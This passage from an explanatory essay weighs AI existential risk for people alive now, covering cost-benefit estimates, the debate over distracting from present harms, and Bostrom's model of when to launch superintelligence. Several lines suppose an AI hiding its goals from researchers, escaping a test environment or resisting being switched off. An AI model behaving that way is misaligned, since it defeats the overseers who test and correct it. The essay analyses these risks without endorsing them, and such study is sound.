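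Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses this distinction against maxipok. Its example is a world where terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also be more authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable forever. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future in that case, the change in expected value is

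(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

If the future is worth 100 without the world government, introducing one changes the expected value by 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government because it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom argues in defence that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with few in between. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best one, so getting humanity onto that path would be nearly all that mattered. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.

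Another defence of maxipok is that value may have a low upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. Few people would give up that world for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that world is close to the limit, many other futures might be too, and survival would matter most. Forethought accepts that this is intuitive but doesn't think it adequately supports maxipok. People who are unsure whether value has such a limit also have a reason to consider the futures in which it doesn't.

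The effects of improving institutions might also fade long before a billion years had passed. Forethought replies that AI could lock in values, laws or the distribution of power this century, in which case reforms made beforehand could last as long as the consequences of preventing extinction. Without such lock-in, the case for working on flourishing is much weaker. A high constant risk of extinction would weaken it too, because a better future is worth less if it is likely to be short.

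Improving the future also requires more knowledge than preserving it. Someone trying to prevent extinction only needs to believe that the future will probably be good, whereas someone designing a permanent constitution has to know which values to put in it. Besides ways to improve irreversible decisions, Forethought therefore recommends ways of postponing them, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and rules that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

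## Reducing the risk for the sake of people alive now

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so someone who gives no weight to later generations still has a strong reason to prevent it. Governments already have methods for deciding how much to spend on protecting people from car crashes and polluted air, and several researchers have applied these methods to AI and other global risks. They conclude that governments should spend far more than they do on reducing these risks, although the figures depend heavily on a few uncertain assumptions.

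### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefits using the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This does not mean that a person would agree to die for that sum. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that people also mistake the figure for the economic output lost when someone dies, which is how economists calculated it in the 1960s and 1970s.

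Economists estimate the value from surveys or from behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives separate values for high-, middle- and low-income countries.

Now suppose a government can cut the chance that all 330 million people in its country will die by one in a thousand, for example from 5% to 4.9%. This saves 330,000 lives on average, and at $10 million a life it is worth

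0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

or $10,000 per person. (Cutting the 5% risk by a thousandth *of itself* would be worth only $165 billion.) No unborn person appears in this calculation, and the answer would be the same if the disaster spared every other country.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for the United States

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They take their risks for the next hundred years from Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

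1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

or 17%, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the US government. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. They value a life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years:

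0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025. The package is therefore worth its cost even on the narrowest person-affecting view and if the US government ignores everyone abroad. They consider these assumptions cautious and think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

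Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which might not kill five billion people. The danger to people alive now may therefore be smaller than Shulman and Thornley assume.

Another is that the package contains very little work on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for preventing pandemics. The package as a whole could therefore pass the test even if the AI work achieved nothing. But on the same cautious assumptions, the AI work would be worth $10 billion if it had even a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade.

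The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because their benefit can be estimated from past pandemics, whereas there has never been an AI takeover to base an estimate on. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

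### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley do not think longtermists should ask governments to go much further. A government that treated the loss of later generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists to abandon mildly risky research, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it might have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think it would lower existential risk only slightly more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would.

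Their reason is that the best measures already pass the ordinary test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen will infect more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size will become an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak became a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

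The value of some projects depends on whether we count later generations. A refuge that protected a few thousand people could allow humanity to recover from a disaster, but it would save almost none of the people alive now. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, ranks higher for people alive now than for the long-term future, since Ord estimates that a full-scale war is fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

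Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for refuges if they wanted to. An average of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. This approach respects voters' wishes, but it makes the protection of later generations depend on how much present voters care about them.

They also think their policy is politically realistic because American agencies have had to compare costs and benefits since the 1980s. That became less certain in January 2026, when, according to The Daily Beast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by reducing two major air pollutants. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that this went against decades of expert advice.

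### The cost of saving a year of life

Gregory Lewis made an earlier estimate for the whole world in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he assumed that sudden extinction would take 32.5 years from each of them, or 247 billion years of life in total. He put the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth of itself. With these figures, the spending saves

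247 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000

years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis's model treats the inputs as uncertain and gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

Lewis concludes that reducing existential risk would be a good use of money on a person-affecting view, but probably not the best one. It costs less per year of life saved than much healthcare in rich countries, but far more than the best global health programmes, which Thorstad estimates save a year of life for about $100. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, and the same money still removed a hundredth of it, Lewis's mean estimate would fall to about $920 per year of life. Even then, someone who cares only about people alive now would do more good by buying bednets, unless they knew of an unusually cheap way to reduce the risk.

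On the narrowest view, preventing a disaster ten years from now is worth less than preventing one today, because some of the people who count will have died by then and children born in the meantime do not count. Lewis expected much of the risk to come later, which would make spending now less worthwhile. By the same reasoning, people who expect dangerous AI within a few years have more reason to spend now.

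### Jones's estimates for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, then valuing a life at $10 million makes removing that risk worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year.

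That calculation assumes that money could eliminate the risk, so Jones built a model in which it removes only part of it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, and δ(x) is the chance if people spend x. The fraction φ is the part of the risk that spending can affect, and α determines how quickly spending reduces that part. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and comes at the end of ten years. Spending can affect half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of *that*. Later generations count for nothing. The table shows how much of GDP his model recommends spending each year, and how the answer changes when he changes one assumption.

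| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can affect only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the part that spending can affect | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
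| Later generations count for as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with values chosen at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

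The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person. But GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years of this spending would cost each person

10 × 0.158 × $85,000 ≈ $134,000

Jones's model seems to include only one year's cost for ten years of spending. On his baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk, so it would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were at least 3.4%. Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than that, and some measures might be much cheaper than Jones assumes. Large spending could therefore still be justified, but his percentages are weak evidence for it.

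Actual spending is far lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, puts 1% of American GDP at about $300 billion. It cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. McAleese worked from databases of grants, which may miss much of what AI companies spend.

Underspending is not surprising even if everyone would benefit from a safer world, because anyone who works for one bears much of the cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction also makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

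### Three doubts about these calculations

All three estimates begin with a probability that nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley's package needs to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.08 percentage points to pay for itself through benefits to Americans alive now. If the risk this decade is 1.85%, the package would have to remove about 4% of that risk. If the risk is a tenth as high, it would have to remove more than 40%, which is much less plausible.

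There is also little evidence about how far money would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment clarifies their belief but does not test it. Jones does not say what his hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. Paying more researchers might help a lot, or hardly at all if the main problem is that companies are racing one another.

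The third doubt is whether the value of a statistical life applies to extinction at all. EPA (2021) describes it as a way of valuing slight changes in small risks, added up over everyone affected. Researchers typically ask people about changes of around one in 10,000 in a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's risk by about half that much per year, so their use of the method is close to the usual one. Jones's 1% is a hundred times larger than the typical change. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. EPA also admitted in its 2024 guidelines that the studies behind its figure are old and may no longer reflect people's preferences even about ordinary risks.

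People may also value protection from very unlikely disasters much less. For this reason, the American judge Richard Posner, who applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in 2004, valued each life at only $50,000. At that value, the $3.3 trillion in the first example falls to $16.5 billion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether courts should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, criticises Posner's choice. People find tiny probabilities hard to think about, so what they will pay to reduce them may be a poor measure of how much they value their lives.

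Other critics think the standard method undervalues extinction. Nassim Taleb and others argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because the harm lasts forever and is effectively infinite. But this argument relies on the value of the lost future, so someone who counts only people alive now cannot use it. On the narrow view, extinction is so bad because of the number of deaths, and multiplying the value of one life by that number is a reasonable place to start.

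### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that discussing the risk of extinction from AI harms people alive now by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does to them. AI systems reproduce social prejudices when they help make decisions about people, and people use them to spread misinformation and make pornographic deepfakes. The critics point out that these harms are documented and have identifiable victims, whereas a rogue superintelligence is speculation.

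A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It argued that such talk encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Thorstad adds that talk of distant catastrophes lets companies look responsible and politicians look busy while they neglect present harm.

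In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out this argument step by step and found most of it unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear of extinction does. They also doubt that companies would gain from the strategy the critics describe, since telling people that a product might kill them invites regulation. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023.

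California's example shows that politicians can deal with present harms while others worry about extinction, but not what they would have done if nobody had raised extinction. The vetoed bill took up legislators' time, and without it they might have passed a stronger law on discrimination, or no AI law at all.

### What Hoes and Gilardi found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but also 1,500 from Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, with short introductions. Others saw headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines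 in the same newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

In every group in the largest experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about extinction raised their rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised the rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points.

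In one result that pointed the other way, people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction reduces their fear of discrimination. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and the critics are mainly concerned about institutions. A foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects, and a parliamentary committee that spends its session on one bill has less time for another. The people who make these decisions may also respond differently from members of an online panel.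 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. Answering them would require evidence about budgets, staff and laws, and a way to estimate how these would have changed without the warnings.

People who want the public to demand action on extinction may even do better to talk about AI's threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about these more personal threats. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have practical experience but also an interest in finding messages that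 work.

### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that compete

Many safeguards would help with both kinds of harm. If AI companies have to let independent experts examine their models before release, the experts can look for racial bias and for signs that a model deceives its users. A law protecting employees who report dangers would cover reports of a leak of private data and of a model that escapes its test environment. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and use it for fraud, or for terrorists to steal one and use it to design a virus. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk.

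The risk of extinction from AI needs separate work because different disasters depend on different mistakes. Some critics disagree. According to Swoboda and colleagues, they reason that an AI disaster would require people to be careless, greedy or malicious, and that society already has reasons to guard against these failings. But an engineer who checks a hiring program for discrimination may never ask whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. Somebody has to study that possibility to know which precautions it requires.

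The two concerns compete when a measure helps with only one. Removing racist and abusive text from training data can make a chatbot less offensive, but would do little to stop a misaligned superintelligence. A rule that covers only the largest models could miss a small program that wrongly refuses people loans. California's governor gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Researchers who spend their careers studying hypothetical takeovers are not available to investigate programs that employers use today.

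Slowing AI development would give workers more time to adapt to job loss and safety researchers more time to prepare. But retraining workers does not make an AI takeover less likely, and an AI system that always obeys its owner could still put millions of people out of work. A government concerned only with people alive now would therefore have to divide its money between addressing harms that are certain and preventing a disaster that might never happen.

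## Why people alive now might gain from building superintelligence soon

Everyone alive now will die, most within a few decades, even if nobody ever builds a dangerous AI system. Superintelligence might change that by finding a cure for ageing, so people who care only about those alive now have a reason to want it soon as well as a reason to fear it. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the case for protecting later generations, weighs these reasons in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He concludes that even a high risk of extinction could be worth accepting for the sake of existing people, though he does not claim that this settles what anyone should do.

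### Risky surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone can avoid the danger of Russian roulette by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and such deaths would continue even if every AI company closed.

He prefers to compare humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient. Without it, the chance of dying on any particular day is small, but it adds up, and the patient will probably die within months. A successful operation would bring many more years in better health. Whether to have the operation now depends on how risky it is, how much the patient would gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

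In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

### The 97% limit

The average person alive now has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is in the early thirties. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that level, people would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom considers this figure cautious because it still includes deaths from causes such as accidents, many of which a superintelligence might also prevent.

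Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This limit is so high because the gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

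and the limit would fall to 33%. Better lives would raise it again. If those 60 years were twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Launching at such a risk could still be unwise, because people might do much better by waiting. The figure is a limit on the risk of extinction, and a takeover by misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Bostrom therefore suggests that even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable on his assumptions, but this would be true only if many people both survived the takeover and got the new medicine.

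### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone, but some people die in the meantime. The model uses four quantities:

- m₀ is each person's yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
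- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term covers life before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch and then surviving it, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay that makes E(t) as large as possible is

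t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Take a risk that falls by 10% of itself each year, so that r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is

ln(0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243)/0.105 ≈ 0.7 years

and from a starting risk of 50% it is about 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would cost about as much as it gained.

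For the average person, launching superintelligence at once with a 50% risk gives a life expectancy of 700 years, while waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. However, 21% of people alive now would die of ordinary causes before the launch.

In the model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is shorter when safety work lowers the risk very quickly or very slowly than when it does so at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

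The model assumes that people alive now die at a constant rate of one in 40 each year, or about 200 million in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive now are young and will die decades from now. This matters because the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, not on how long the average person has left. With a yearly death rate of 0.76%, the best delay starting from a 20% risk is about 11 years instead of 0.7, and from a 50% risk it is about 20 years instead of 9.4. These delays are somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age. Even so, the model's constant rate of one in 40 makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is.

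### Patience, quality of life and caution

If people discount their own future at 3% a year, the centuries after a launch lose most of their value. The limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to

1 − (m₁ + 0.03)/(m₀ + 0.03) ≈ 44%

Discounting also makes it worth waiting longer for safety.

Better lives after the launch, by contrast, favor launching sooner, since every year of delay postpones them. But this justifies only a limited amount of hurry, because people must survive the launch to enjoy those lives. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year and the same 3% discount, the optimal delay is still about three and a half years even if life afterwards is infinitely good.

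People may also be cautious about gambling with the years they expect to have. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To represent this, Bostrom makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a rate from health economics studies. The table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by 10% a year and keeps the constant death rate of one in 40. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

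| Assumption | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are cautious about gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These changes move the date by a few years at most. Correcting the death rate makes a bigger difference than any of them.

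### Pausing once AGI exists

Safety work may become much more productive once researchers have the system they are worried about, because they can test it, add safeguards to it and use it to speed up their research. Until then, they can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Bostrom assumes that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then gradually slower as researchers run out of easy problems.

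This makes a short pause at that point especially valuable. In an invented example, AGI exists and has a 20% chance of killing everyone if its makers release it. A year of work halves the risk to 10%, while 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. If progress then slows so much that another year would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, a second year of delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

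In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts for months or a few years. In some, it is also best to reach AGI sooner, because that brings forward the period when safety work is most productive. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that safety work will progress rapidly once AGI exists. If a dangerous system could hide its goals from researchers or escape while they were studying it, the time after AGI exists might be the worst time to start.

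Safety tests could also help decide when to end the pause. In one version of the model, the first AGI's chance of killing everyone is unknown. It could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. The probability of failing a test equals the true risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. A single pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%, leaving aside any safety work done in the meantime. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and otherwise keep working on safety. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a test fails.

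A badly designed pause could do harm. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen:

- Development moves to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances dangerously fast when it ends.
- Governments build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce the pause.
- A temporary ban becomes permanent.

He worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when competitors catch up. But he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. An international ban could last longer, but it would be more likely to become permanent, and the system for enforcing it could eventually become oppressive. He lists these as possible dangers without estimating how likely each one is.

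### Why old and young would choose different dates

An 85-year-old who waits ten years for a safer launch will probably not live to see it, while a 20-year-old almost certainly will. The timing model shows how far apart their interests are. For someone with a yearly risk of death m, the best time to launch is when the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to

(m − m₁)/(m + r)

If safety work cuts the risk from launching superintelligence by 10% a year, a person with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch once that risk is below 48%. For a middle-aged person with a 0.4% chance of dying this year, the threshold is 3%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about the same yearly risk of death as people would have after a cure for ageing. In terms of length of life, she has nothing to gain from a launch this year and could wait until her own risk of death began to rise.

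Bostrom argues that health and wealth, as well as age, affect how soon a person should want superintelligence. People who are ill, poor or miserable should, in his view, usually prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

No single launch date suits everyone, so a government would have to decide whose interests count for more. On a *prioritarian* view, a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours launching earlier, because the old and the sick are badly off and have little time left.

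One could reply that the old, unlike the young, have already had their share of life. Bostrom calls a version of this the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. If that is right, an early launch could take decades of life from the young and give the old little of value, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are often ill, lonely or in pain, and that the new medicine would restore their health. Even now, many old people value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence against the claim that life after seventy has little value, but it doesn't show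 that an 80-year-old's next decade matters as much as a child's chance to grow up.

Concern for relatives complicates the conflict over when to launch superintelligence. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner so that she can benefit. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out, but they might not, because many grandparents would rather die than put a grandchild at risk.

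The conflict could also delay the launch of superintelligence indefinitely. The people who control the launch may always prefer to wait a little longer, because by the time they are old or ill enough to change their minds, younger people may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one company or international body controlled the decision.

### Jones on wealth and longer lives

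AI might make people much richer as well as extend their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for that wealth. His answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

His first model supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of anything else they could buy. They should go on using the AI until the ratio reaches

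growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10

How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. The ratio then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ, because they should stop when the ratio reaches 10% / 2%, or 5, and it is already six.

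In the second model, people take the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI could raise growth to 10% or make consumption infinite. It might also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
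|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, as many economists assume, even infinite wealth justifies no more than a few per cent risk of extinction, but a longer life can justify much more. Halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk to more than a quarter, even though people gain only 100 years, far fewer than in Bostrom's main example. This is because cures and extinction both change people's chances of staying alive, so the benefit of a cure can directly offset the risk of extinction. Extra wealth can offset that risk only to the extent that people still have a use for it.

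Most of this effect comes from people living longer. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year in this model, so a life with a 1% yearly death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67. People should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, even if extra wealth were worth nothing.

The model allows for births, but its results are the same if only people alive now count and those people discount their own future at 1% a year.

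Jones also points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept larger risks than rich people. This agrees with Bostrom's view that the badly off would prefer an earlier launch. It also means that well-paid AI researchers may overestimate or underestimate how much risk the rest of the world should take.

The second model only compares using AI now with never using it. Jones accepts that delay might be better if safety work could reduce the risk. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model and considers pauses, and a 2025 correction found that some pause was best in certain cases. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

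### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people without asking them. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he does not insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a permanent ban.

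The objection that people have not consented to the risk stands even if every number in the paper is right. A doctor may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. However, delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Somebody dying of cancer might want an early launch, and a majority vote to wait would leave that person without a possible cure. Killing people without their consent seems worse than failing to save them, but a vote should still take the interests of the dying into account.

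Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. Defenders of the model could say that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström objects that overruling them on a matter like this would be paternalistic. Many people also care about things the model leaves out, such as whether humanity continues and whether they can understand the world they live in. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, because they belong to people who already exist.

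In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom defended the narrow view as possibly one part of a more plausible morality and said it is useful to find out what it implies, though he would not argue that it is correct. He added that governments mostly serve their present citizens and give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so the narrow view is closer to ordinary politics than the impersonal view is. Häggström expected a defence of this kind and calls it a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before the other half exists.

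The paper says it supports no particular policy. But it also says, without qualification, that surgery is the right comparison, so readers could easily take it as advice.

### Long lives for a few

One reader of the paper pointed out that expected years of life can make a massacre look like an improvement. If someone killed 97% of humanity and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would be

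0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years

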